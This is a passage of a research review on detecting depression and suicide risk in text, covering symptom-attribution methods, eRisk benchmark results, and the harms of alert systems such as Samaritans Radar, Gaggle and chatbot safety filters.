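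The prompt set "no" as the default answer for both models. When GPT-4.1 rejected a post without high confidence, the annotators agreed only 46% of the time. Alqahtani and colleagues suspect that the default made the models reject some real disclosures. If so, a cautious instruction, like preference optimization for Llama, avoids false alarms but misses people who express themselves indirectly.

Chatbots respond to at least some distress that users express without naming it. In *Please Reach Out*, Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) sent 840 short first-person statements to eight models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The statements covered symptoms of depression and anxiety at three levels of severity, plus a neutral level. Some implied suicidal thoughts without naming them, such as "I want to go away forever," and nearly every reply to these recommended a professional or a helpline.

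All eight models also recommended help in response to a statement that described no problem, "My energy levels have not changed much." Benson and colleagues measured whether the models recommended help, not whether they judged the speaker to be depressed, and a chatbot may reasonably suggest a doctor without concluding that someone is ill. The statements were all about the speaker, so the results don't show how the models respond when a user writes about a depressed sister. When the prompt told a model to play a fictional character, recommendations fell by more than 50% for most models.

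Small models may miss implicit expression even though they represent the emotion internally. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested six versions of Llama and Gemma with 1 to 9 billion parameters on short scenes without emotion words. One scene described a table set for two, an untouched plate, and a photo beside a small urn. Simple classifiers, called probes, trained on the numbers inside each network separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly in all six models. The probes did less well at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, scoring 1% to 7% lower than on text with emotion words.

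Keeman concludes that these models do more than spot keywords. The probes support this for the models' internal processing, but a model may not use all of that information in its answer. Detecting emotion is also much easier than recognising depression. The scene with the urn conveys grief, but neither a person nor a program could diagnose depression from it.

A similar confusion appeared in a much larger model. In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to estimate PHQ-9 scores from people's accounts of a happy and a distressing memory. Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which the model's confident estimate differed from the questionnaire result. Both agreed with the model's estimate in 12 and disagreed with each other in the other four, but they criticised some of its reasoning. In one case, the model had given too much weight to a parent's distressed words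 about a dead son when it judged the parent's current mood. In another, one psychiatrist thought it had mistaken past symptoms for present ones.

Explicit language seems to make the task easier for larger models, though the evidence is indirect. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of 0.724 on the accounts of memories and 0.875 on a set of clinical interviews. Moon and colleagues point out that people in such interviews often name their symptoms, which lets keywords directly influence the predictions of the researchers' own model. But the interviews were more than seven times as long as the accounts of memories, so the gap can't be attributed to explicit language alone.

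A convincing explanation does not show that a model has read a post correctly. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the signs of depression in 1,017 posts labelled by clinicians. Another run of GPT-4.1 rated the explanations' coherence above 4.9 out of 5 on average, but the symptoms named in them matched the clinicians' labels with an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.63. Some of the mismatch may come from the scoring, which used keyword matching to find symptoms in each explanation and could have missed those described correctly in unexpected words.

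## Methods that ask whose state is described and which symptoms are present

A program can work in steps instead of making one yes-or-no judgement. It identifies whose state the text describes, then that person's symptoms, then whether the text presents those symptoms as real and current. Finally, it gives a verdict, or abstains if the text contains too little evidence. ConText covers the first and third steps for clinical notes, and the eleven questions from Shao and colleagues cover the first two for tweets.

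The table applies the steps to two invented posts. The first is "My sister's been so depressed since the divorce. She hardly sleeps, and I'm worn out from driving over every night." The second is "Third week of cereal for dinner. Back to bed once the kids have left, can't follow a page of a book. They'd be better off with their dad."

| Step | Post about the sister | Post about the cereal |
|---|---|---|
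| **Whose state?** | The sister's mood and sleep, the writer's tiredness | The writer's, although no sentence says "I" |
| **Which symptoms does the writer have?** | Low energy | Low energy, poor concentration, feelings of worthlessness |
| **Real and current?** | Yes | Yes, apparently for over two weeks |
| **Verdict on the writer** | Abstain, because one symptom with an obvious cause is too little | Flag for follow-up |

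An error in the first step can make the final result wrong. If the program attributes the whole first post to the writer, it finds low mood, poor sleep and low energy, correctly confirms that all three are current, and flags the wrong person. If it identifies the writer by looking for "I", it misses the writer of the second post and never checks for symptoms. If each of the four steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right only 66% of the time.

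*Candidate Generation and Definition-Guided Verification for Sentence-Level Depression Symptom Recognition* (Li, Barata and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter sequence. One model picks the most likely of nine symptoms for a sentence. A second model receives the sentence, the whole post and a short definition of that symptom, and decides whether the symptom is present, with instructions to watch for negation and purely past symptoms. The pair was more accurate than a single classifier trained on the same data. But if the first model picks "sleep" for a sentence about fatigue, the second can only reject "sleep" and can't replace it with "fatigue", so the pair misses the fatigue.

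### From counted phrases to learned symptoms

In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Thong Nguyen and colleagues tested how strictly a model should depend on symptoms when judging whether a Reddit user is depressed. Most of their models can use only an earlier stage's output on the nine PHQ-9 symptoms.

The strictest model searches a user's posts for 968 patterns written by hand, such as "can't sleep", and flags the user if the number of matches exceeds a threshold. A slightly less strict model passes the matches to a small neural network, which can give some groups of posts more weight than others.

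The next models replace the patterns with nine trained classifiers, one per symptom. Nguyen and colleagues collected training posts by searching for the patterns, then removed cheerful posts, hypotheticals, negations and posts in which the pronoun nearest the match was third-person. They also made counterexamples by changing "I" to "she" in posts that described a symptom. The training data therefore included examples close to the subject swap that is missing from published tests of depression classifiers.

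A depression model then receives either the nine scores for each post or the longer vectors (lists of numbers) used to compute them. Another version adds a tenth score, which can be trained to capture any useful signal. The unconstrained model skips the symptom stage and uses BERT's representation of each post directly.

The researchers used three Reddit datasets: RSDD, a smaller eRisk competition set of users with stated diagnoses, and a recreation of the r/depression and r/AskReddit data from Wolohan and colleagues. The table averages their results, with three tests on the training dataset and six on a different one.

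| Model | F1, same dataset | F1, new dataset | AUROC, same dataset | AUROC, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Counted patterns** | 0.40 | 0.39 | – | – |
| **Patterns with a neural network** | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| **Nine symptom scores** | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| **Nine symptom vectors** | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| **Nine scores plus a free one** | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
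| **Unconstrained BERT** | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

BERT's F1 falls by almost half on a new dataset. The F1 of the models limited to nine symptoms falls less, but it is 0.08 to 0.14 lower on the original dataset.

The F1 scores exaggerate the advantage, because every trained model kept the same cutoff of 0.5 on new data. When BERT was trained on the r/depression data and tested on the eRisk users, its F1 was only 0.15 because the cutoff was in the wrong place. It ranked the users almost as well as the vector model did, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.86. Without the models trained on the r/depression data, BERT's average F1 on new datasets is 0.44, against 0.48 for the vector model. The constraint still helps, but much of the gap in F1 comes from the r/depression training set.

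The constraint excludes any sign of depression outside the nine symptoms. The tenth score recovers such signs on the original dataset and raises F1 there from 0.55 to 0.69, but it lowers AUROC on new datasets from 0.83 to 0.78. Some of what it learns must therefore be specific to the original dataset. The models also don't apply the questionnaire's two-week period. The researchers tried adding up symptoms over two weeks, but many users had posted too little in any such period, and the results were worse.

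On 900 hand-labelled posts, the symptom classifiers' F1 ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for appetite. One typical mistake was treating "I completely lost my interest in him" as a symptom. Training without the counterexamples that change "I" to "she" lowered the average F1 by about 0.06, and putting the third-person posts back among the positive examples lowered it by about 0.03. Both results suggest that it helps to train the classifiers on whose symptom a post describes, although the paper gives no separate error rate for posts about other people.

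### Ranking sentences about the writer

From 2023 to 2025, eRisk ran a task that depends on whose state a sentence describes. Competitors had to search millions of Reddit sentences and rank those most relevant to each of the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory.

*Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2024* (Parapar, Martín-Rodilla and colleagues, 2024) counts a sentence as relevant only if it is about the symptom and gives information about the writer's own state. Under its guidelines, "My sister has no energy at all" is not relevant to loss of energy because it is about someone else. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same rule.

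A sentence can be relevant to a symptom without expressing it. "I have just recharged my batteries" is relevant to loss of energy, and "I feel quite happy lately" is relevant to sadness. A perfect ranking would therefore include sentences from both depressed and cheerful people, and another step would have to separate them.

Human assessors found the rule hard to apply. In *DepreSym* (Pérez and Parapar, 2023), a psychologist and two computer scientists judged the 2023 sentences. On the first three symptoms, the median kappa between pairs of assessors was 0.38, and it rose to 0.55 when they judged the same sentences again after meeting to resolve ambiguities. Over all 21 symptoms, the kappas ranged from 0.58 to 0.65. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure for the whole group, was 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually want for reliable labels.

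| Year | Sentences judged | Relevant according to at least two assessors | Relevant according to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 21,580 | 21% | 11% |
| **2024** | 14,814 | 45% | 29% |
| **2025** | 11,042 | 55% | 31% |

The organisers score each ranking by average precision. They calculate the precision at the position of each relevant sentence and average the results, counting relevant sentences that the system never found as zero. When they counted the labels that at least two assessors agreed on, the best scores were 0.375 in 2024 and 0.354 in 2025. When they counted only unanimous labels, the best scores were 0.392 and 0.269. The collections differed between the two years, so the lower scores in 2025 don't show that systems got worse.

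The top-ranked sentences are relevant much more often than these averages suggest. In 2024, an average of 99% of the first ten sentences one system returned for each symptom were relevant. A word-matching method reached 88%, although its average precision was only 0.203. These methods easily find some sentences about the writer but have difficulty finding the rest.

Results from Munz, Aharon and colleagues (2025) suggest that filtering by person can help. In *Semantic Retrieval of BDI Symptoms in User Writings*, they searched for sentences similar in meaning to the questionnaire's answers, then expanded the search with examples from earlier data. Adding a filter labelled "fp", apparently for "first person", improved the expanded search from 0.197 to 0.227, but the original search, without the expansion or the filter, did better at 0.240.

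The 2025 scores are the latest for this task. For 2026, CLEF, the conference that hosts eRisk, lists sentence ranking for ADHD symptoms instead, and its depression tasks now use conversations.

### Leaving questions unanswered

A method from November 2026 comes closest to the full sequence. Manduru and Domeniconi (2026), in *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans*, use the open model Gemma 3 27B to fill in the Beck questionnaire from a person's Reddit history:

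1. The model copies out the shortest first-person passage that expresses a symptom, with instructions to ignore advice, quotations and other people's experiences. The software discards any passage that doesn't appear word for word in the post.
2. For each symptom, an algorithm picks a few passages that represent the rest.
3. The model decides whether these passages show the writer's own symptom, answering "present", "uncertain" or "absent".
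4. If the answer is "absent", the symptom scores 0. Otherwise the model chooses a score from 0 to 3.

If the first step finds no passage for a symptom, the program leaves that question blank.

The first step removes many misleading posts. A rival method that searched by similarity of meaning selected a post reassuring someone else that they were "not worthless", because it resembled one of the questionnaire's answers, but the new method rejected it. Precision rose from 10% to 17%, and recall from 65% to 68%. Both precision figures are probably too low, because annotators had labelled only some of the sentences.

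The second step matters because people repeat themselves. The number of passages about a symptom had almost no correlation with its actual severity (0.02 to 0.03), but when the model was given all of them, it gave higher scores to people with more passages (a correlation of about 0.5). Choosing representative passages raised the share of exactly correct answers by 2 to 7 percentage points. The check in the third step had a smaller effect, raising that share by 1.7 and 1.0 points in two collections and lowering it by 0.7 in the third.

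Across the three collections, the program answered about two thirds of the questions. It chose the same answer as the user 34% to 36% of the time, compared with 33% to 34% for the best competing method in each collection on the same questions. Random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time, so severity is hard to judge even with evidence.

A blank also means something different from a 0. When Manduru and Domeniconi scored every blank as 0, the program put only 20% of the 2021 users in the correct severity category, compared with 56% for the best competing system. Many of the users evidently had symptoms that the program didn't find in their posts.

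In one case, a mistake in the first step can still turn "unknown" into "no", even when the third step works correctly. Suppose the first step wrongly copies out "She hardly sleeps" from the post about the sister and finds nothing else about sleep. The third step should answer "absent", because the passage isn't about the writer, and the writer then scores 0 for sleep problems. If the first step had ignored the passage, the question would have stayed blank.

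A model given the option to abstain may not use it. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) asked four open models which of two simulated patients seemed more at risk of depression, and allowed "Neither" when the evidence was insufficient. Two of the models never answered "Neither" in 66 comparisons, although they got 9 and 15 comparisons wrong. The other two answered "Neither" four and six times.

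### Learning emotion alongside illness

Another approach trains a model to recognise emotions as well as reports of illness, on the theory that people express more emotion about their own health than in general information. Aduragba, Yu and Cristea (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning for Personal Health Mention Detection on Social Media*, trained one BERT model on both tasks at once. The two tasks share the network but have separate output layers, and training reduces

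loss = λ × health loss + (1 − λ) × emotion loss,

where λ sets how much the health task counts. In a second design, Aduragba, Yu and Cristea (2022), in *Incorporating Emotions into Health Mention Classification Task on Social Media*, joined the outputs of two BERT models, one for each task.

The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the labels. SELF2020 contains mostly health forum posts, and ILL2021 contains tweets about Parkinson's disease, cancer and diabetes.

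| Dataset | BERT alone | Shared model | BERT alone, second paper | Two joined models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PHM2017** | 81.82 | 82.37 | 81.66 | 83.90 |
| **SELF2020** | 76.73 | 77.44 | 70.13 | 77.28 |
| **ILL2021** | 91.45 | 91.81 | 91.25 | 91.88 |

The shared model gained less than one point on each dataset. Weaker models sometimes gained more. RoBERTa rose from 65.58 to 70.70 on PHM2017, but it got worse on two of the four datasets tested.

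The joined models gain between 0.6 and 7 points. The largest gain is doubtful because BERT alone scored 76.73 on SELF2020, almost as high as the joined models, when the researchers tuned its settings more thoroughly in the first paper. Extra capacity could also explain the gains, since two networks have more capacity than one and the joined-model paper doesn't test a pair without emotion training.

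Unlike the test of WESPAD, these experiments use separate labels for a writer's own illness and someone else's in PHM2017. But neither paper reports results for each of those labels or for depression alone. Emotion may help separate personal posts from awareness campaigns. It is less likely to show whose illness a post describes, because someone writing about a depressed sister may be as sad as someone writing about their own depression.

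### Pronouns, unusual wording and the cost of labels

Critics of stepwise methods can point out that pronouns are a poor guide to the person described. "Asking for a friend, is it normal to sleep fourteen hours a day?" may well be about the writer. "'I can't do this anymore,' my brother said" contains "I" but describes the brother, and the post about cereal doesn't contain "I".

Even a large difference in pronoun use may not produce a useful detector. Kara, Martín Peña and Raithel (2025), in *FU-TU-DFKI@eRisk 2025*, found that "I" and "me" made up 4.81% of depressed users' words and 2.50% of other users'. Their system combined a MentalBERT model with features such as "I" followed by verbs typical of depressed users, and it classified users only after at least five messages. It detected 97% of the depressed users, but only 17% of the users it flagged were depressed, compared with 11% if it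 had flagged everyone. Because the system combined many signals, pronouns alone can't explain this result.

Using the surrounding text to work out who is meant seems reasonable for quotations and sentences with missing subjects, but the eRisk judgements provide little support for it. In 2023, assessors saw each sentence alone, and of the sentences that at least two assessors accepted, all three accepted 55%. From 2024, they also saw the sentences before and after. The figure rose to 66% that year but fell to 56% in 2025, and differences between the collections could explain either change. If the context doesn't make clear who "a friend" is, the program should abstain.

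Symptom lists can also miss symptoms described in unusual wording. In a test on 2,529 labelled sentences, the first step of Manduru and Domeniconi's method found only 41% of the symptoms that annotators had marked. They acknowledge that it may miss implicit evidence. On whole posts, raising the minimum confidence from 0.70 to 0.85 cut recall from 68% to 33%, while precision rose from 17% to 30%. Shao and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tuned Llama.

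Trained classifiers can recognise some wording that their developers didn't list. Nguyen and colleagues divided the patterns for each symptom into two groups, trained classifiers on posts matching one group and tested them on posts matching the other. F1 ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. This is good evidence that the classifiers go beyond memorised phrases, but the researchers had also thought of the test phrases, so it doesn't show that the classifiers would detect symptoms described in a metaphor or in the post about cereal.

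More detailed labels also take more expert time. Each of the three assessors spent about 70 hours judging the 2023 eRisk sentences. Pérez and Parapar suggest having GPT-4 discard the irrelevant sentences first, and estimate that this would save each assessor about 49 hours. But GPT-4 would also have discarded 7% of the sentences that all three assessors considered relevant, and 14% of those that at least two did. It would therefore have discarded a larger share of the disputed sentences, which may include much of the implicit expression. A newer model might discard fewer relevant sentences.

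Nguyen and colleagues used their patterns to collect training examples, so they needed hand labels only for the 900 test posts. But someone still has to write the patterns, and the training examples contain only symptoms worded in ways that match them.

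## What these errors do when alerts reach real people

A false positive in a research dataset only lowers the system's score, but in real use it can lead to an email to an acquaintance, a call to a parent or a visit from the police. Most systems that send such alerts look for signs of suicide or self-harm rather than depression, but jokes, essays and writing about other people mislead them in much the same way.

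### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans is a British charity that offers emotional support to people in distress. On 29 October 2014 it launched Samaritans Radar, a free tool that searched tweets for words and phrases. These included "depressed", "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to", according to the BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app*.

Radar checked the tweets of everyone a subscriber followed. When it found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet, with a question about whether they were worried and advice on how to help. Samaritans wanted to reduce the chance that friends would miss a call for help.

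A tweet such as "My brother is depressed" would probably have triggered an alert about the writer. Samaritans had anticipated some general mentions. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, organisations that regularly tweeted the trigger phrases could ask to be excluded from Radar. The charity later let individuals do the same.

Jokes were another problem for Radar, which Samaritans conceded was "not good at sarcasm and jokes yet", according to How We Get To Next's *Why an App Monitoring Your Distress on Twitter Does More Harm*. Digiday reproduces a mocking tweet from someone who was making a jazz mixtape and thought of ending it all "with a bit of Alfonzo Blackwell".

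Digiday also reported that Radar had 3,000 subscribers and was monitoring more than 1.6 million accounts, so each subscriber had brought in more than 500 people on average. Radar did not tell those people or ask for their consent.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote to Samaritans that December. The blog Information Rights and Wrongs published the letter in *ICO* (2015). The letter mentions media reports that only 4% of alerts were genuine, which would mean 24 false alarms for every real one. It doesn't explain how that figure was calculated, so it is weak evidence of Radar's precision.

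A false alarm took a moment of the subscriber's attention, but it could do more harm to the writer of the tweet, because a respected suicide prevention charity had told an acquaintance that the writer might be struggling. The regulator argued that people would take such an email more seriously than the original tweet, and that this matters most when the writer was not in distress.

Correct alerts could also do harm. Anyone could subscribe, including a stalker or bully, who would then learn when the person was most vulnerable. People with mental health problems warned that they would censor their tweets, and some locked their accounts or left Twitter. If they stopped writing about their distress, neither Radar nor their friends could detect it. The false positives and the monitoring itself therefore probably made false negatives more likely, and those also harmed people in distress.

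Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015. The regulator concluded that Radar "did risk causing distress to individuals" and was unlikely to comply with data protection law, even though the tweets were public. It also noted that no complaint indicated that anyone had been harmed. Software that handled context better would have sent fewer false alarms but still monitored people without asking them.

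### School accounts

Many American schools monitor what students write on school devices and accounts. Gaggle, which sells such monitoring software, covers about 6 million students, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. Its program scans searches, documents and messages at all hours and sends screenshots of possible problems to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think a case may be serious. If they see imminent danger and nobody at the school answers the phone, they may ask the police to check on the student.

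Other companies may not have people review alerts. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies. Ten said they use AI to flag students' activity, but only six mentioned a team of human reviewers.

In Lurye (2025), *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press analysis found that Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. Precision was a little over a third, even though Gaggle's reviewers are supposed to screen alerts first. The alerts also covered other problems, such as nudity, so this figure is not specific to suicide or depression.

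Natasha Torkzaban, a former Lawrence student, said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health". In Missouri, a school administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts about students who were researching suicide for a class, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). The Missouri alerts came from general mentions of suicide, and Torkzaban's came from somebody else's text. None of the reports describes an alert about a student expressing concern for a friend, but a program that flags an essay for the words "mental health" could easily make that mistake.

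CIRICS's *Spying on students to prevent suicide*, a summary of a New York Times report, describes an alert in Connecticut after which three police officers came to a family's home around midnight. The family's teenage daughter had triggered the alert by typing a line from a poem she had written years before. Her mother called the visit "one of the worst experiences of her life".

The other alert came from Neosho, Missouri, where a girl texted a friend at night that she intended to kill herself. The software alerted a school official, who called the police. By the time her mother and an officer reached her, she had taken an overdose, and they rushed her to hospital. Without the alert, her mother might not have found her until morning. The district's head of counselling was reluctant to turn the system off even for the summer, because "someone could die".

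Less dramatic alerts can help too. A school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, told Bryan and Lurye that families often don't know their child is struggling, and that an alert gives the school a reason to contact them. The counsellor also said students find ways around the software once they know it is flagging them. In Oklahoma, one student stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period.

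Students suffer most of the harm from false alarms, and the monitoring also exposes private information about some students whose alerts are correct. When Bryan and Lurye requested records from the Vancouver district, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents. At least six of the screenshots may have revealed to school staff that a student was gay, transgender or struggling with gender dysphoria. In Durham, North Carolina, the school board stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing several complaints, including that an alert about self-harm had revealed a student's identity to an unsupportive family.

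When the software misses a case, the student in distress and their family are harmed, but none of these reports includes a count of missed cases. Schools don't see the messages the software failed to flag. Bryan and Lurye cite a 2023 report by the research organisation RAND that found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from such software.

### Chatbots

A chatbot can respond to possible distress without telling anyone else. If it mistakenly detects distress, the user may only see an unnecessary helpline number, although repeated warnings could make people less willing to confide in it. If it misses a crisis, it gives an ordinary answer to someone in danger.

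Some developers use a separate filter to trigger a crisis response. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter made by the health company Verily, where most of its authors work, with general moderation models from OpenAI and NVIDIA. OpenAI's model flags 13 categories of policy violation, and NVIDIA's uses 23 risk categories. These are tools for developers, so the results don't show how ChatGPT itself responds.

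The main test used 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 harmless ones. The table also shows precision if 2% of messages came from people in crisis. The last column is calculated from the filters' error rates on a second set of 794 messages.

| Filter | Crises missed | False alarms | Precision at 2%, main test | Precision at 2%, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verily** | 9 | 7 | 72% | 12% |
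| **OpenAI** | 523 | 1 | 90% | 15% |
| **NVIDIA** | 217 | 220 | 6% | 14% |

OpenAI's model missed more than half of the crises, partly because the test included types of crisis outside the model's categories. Verily's filter looks far better, but the harmless messages in the main test were about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet. In the second test, the harmless messages were related to mental health, and Verily's filter wrongly flagged 14% of them, compared with 1% in the main test. Neither test has separate results for messages about a friend. About 91% of the crisis messages in the main test were explicit, such as "I want to kill myself", so the results give little evidence of how well either system detects implicit ones.

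In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot that most of them help make. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When later messages contained only the symbols, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag them.

In the same study, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. A language model used to audit the conversations flagged all six and five others, so its precision was 55%. With only six cases, its true recall could be as low as 54%. Ash had given crisis resources in all six conversations.

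General-purpose chatbots can separate some general questions from dangerous ones. Stamatis and colleagues repeated a test of 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 always answered very-low-risk questions directly and almost never answered very-high-risk ones directly, apart from one that GPT-5.1 answered directly 81% of the time. Ash avoids dangerous answers partly by withholding harmless ones, and it answered even the very-low-risk questions directly only about 5% of the time. Someone researching suicide for an essay would therefore get more help from GPT-5.

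*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) simulated a suicidal teenage girl. In one run, two newer models, Claude and GPT-5.5, asked her directly about suicidal intent in their first responses. Grok 4.3 gave her crisis lines but also validated her harmful beliefs, so a test that checked only for a helpline number would have passed its reply.

Indirect language remains harder for chatbots than explicit statements. The clinical review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* finds that they have become much better at responding to explicit statements but still have significant problems in simulated conversations with young people. Few benchmarks would reveal such failures. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 queries about suicidal thoughts in a large collection of health AI benchmarks, only nine of them in conversational benchmarks.

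As of December 2026, no published test seems to compare how a chatbot responds to a user in distress with how it responds to a user worried about someone else. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) comes closer than most, because its top mark for replies to non-crisis messages requires the chatbot to avoid "overreacting or assuming crisis". But a message about a suicidal friend describes a crisis, so a chatbot should neither ignore it nor treat the user as the person at risk.

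### How many false alarms are worth accepting

Suppose a share p of alerts are correct, a correct alert does an average amount of good B, and a false alarm does an average amount of harm C. Alerts then do more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or B / C > (1 − p) / p.

If a third of alerts are correct, as in Lawrence, the alerts help overall only if a correct one does more than twice as much good as a false alarm does harm. If 4% are correct, it has to do more than 24 times as much good.

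That standard can be easy to meet when someone's life is at stake and a false alarm takes a reviewer two minutes. In the audit of Ash, clinicians read 344 flagged conversations that the safety classifier had missed. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80, and found that Ash had failed to provide crisis resources in three of those. Most of the 344 were false alarms, but no one had to contact the users to review them. For similar reasons, the Boston researchers accepted 30% precision when they searched pregnant women's records.

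The argument is weaker when an alert leads straight to a police visit, because C is then much larger. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Lurye doesn't report how many of these students were in danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said a very high number of children remember such examinations as traumatic.

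B is also easy to overestimate because it is an average over all correct alerts, including those about students whose parents already knew and those that nobody could follow up. If only one correct alert in ten changes what happens, then at 4% precision that one has to do more than 240 times as much good as a false alarm does harm for the alerts to do more good than harm overall. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND report, points out that extra alerts won't prevent suicides in a school with too few counsellors. Vancouver pays about $328,000 for three years of Gaggle, roughly the cost of one more counsellor.

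Human review doesn't remove all these problems. Reviewers can miss context, as the Lawrence figures suggest, and they have to read private writing. Nelson and colleagues also warn of alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many false alarms stop taking alerts seriously. A low threshold therefore makes sense for a private check by trained staff or a gentle question from a chatbot, but contacting parents or the police should require much stronger evidence unless the danger appears immediate.

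### From suicide alerts to depression

Words mislead depression detection in the same ways they mislead suicide detection. A program that flags homework about suicide is likely to flag homework about depression too, and students who hide suicidal thoughts from monitoring software may also hide low mood. An unwanted disclosure to a parent or acquaintance can do harm whichever condition the software was built to detect.

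The precision figures do not apply to depression, because its wording and base rate are different. The argument for acting at midnight does not apply either, because depression without signs of immediate danger can usually wait for a conversation the next day. That gives a program time to gather more evidence and a person time to review it. The PHQ-9 could be the next step, and its item on thoughts of death or self-harm would help identify people who need a faster response. Missing depression for months is still harmful, but the remedy is an offer of help that someone can decline rather than an emergency visit.

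### The worried friend

A student might write, "My friend has been so depressed she's stopped answering anyone, and I don't know what to do." If the school's software attributes the depression to the writer, the counsellor calls in the wrong student (a false positive) and the friend gets no help (a false negative). Ignoring the message because it isn't about the writer would avoid the false positive but still leave the friend without help.

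A chatbot could instead advise the writer on how to approach the friend, when to involve an adult and which helpline to call if the danger seems immediate. It could do this without recording the writer as depressed. A school has a harder choice, because following up would mean acting on secondhand information about a student who may not want the school to know.

*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* (Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues, 2025) describes Alongside, a chatbot that schools buy for students, which checks with the student before alerting school staff. When it detects a possible risk, the chatbot says it is concerned that "you are at risk of serious harm" and asks whether that is right. A student who answers yes can then choose from four explanations, one of which is "someone else needs help." Alongside then notifies school staff. If the student answers no, one of the company's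 clinicians reads the chat within 24 hours.

A student who is worried about a friend can truthfully answer no to the first question, and would then never see the option about someone else. Asking "Is this about you or someone else?" first would avoid this.
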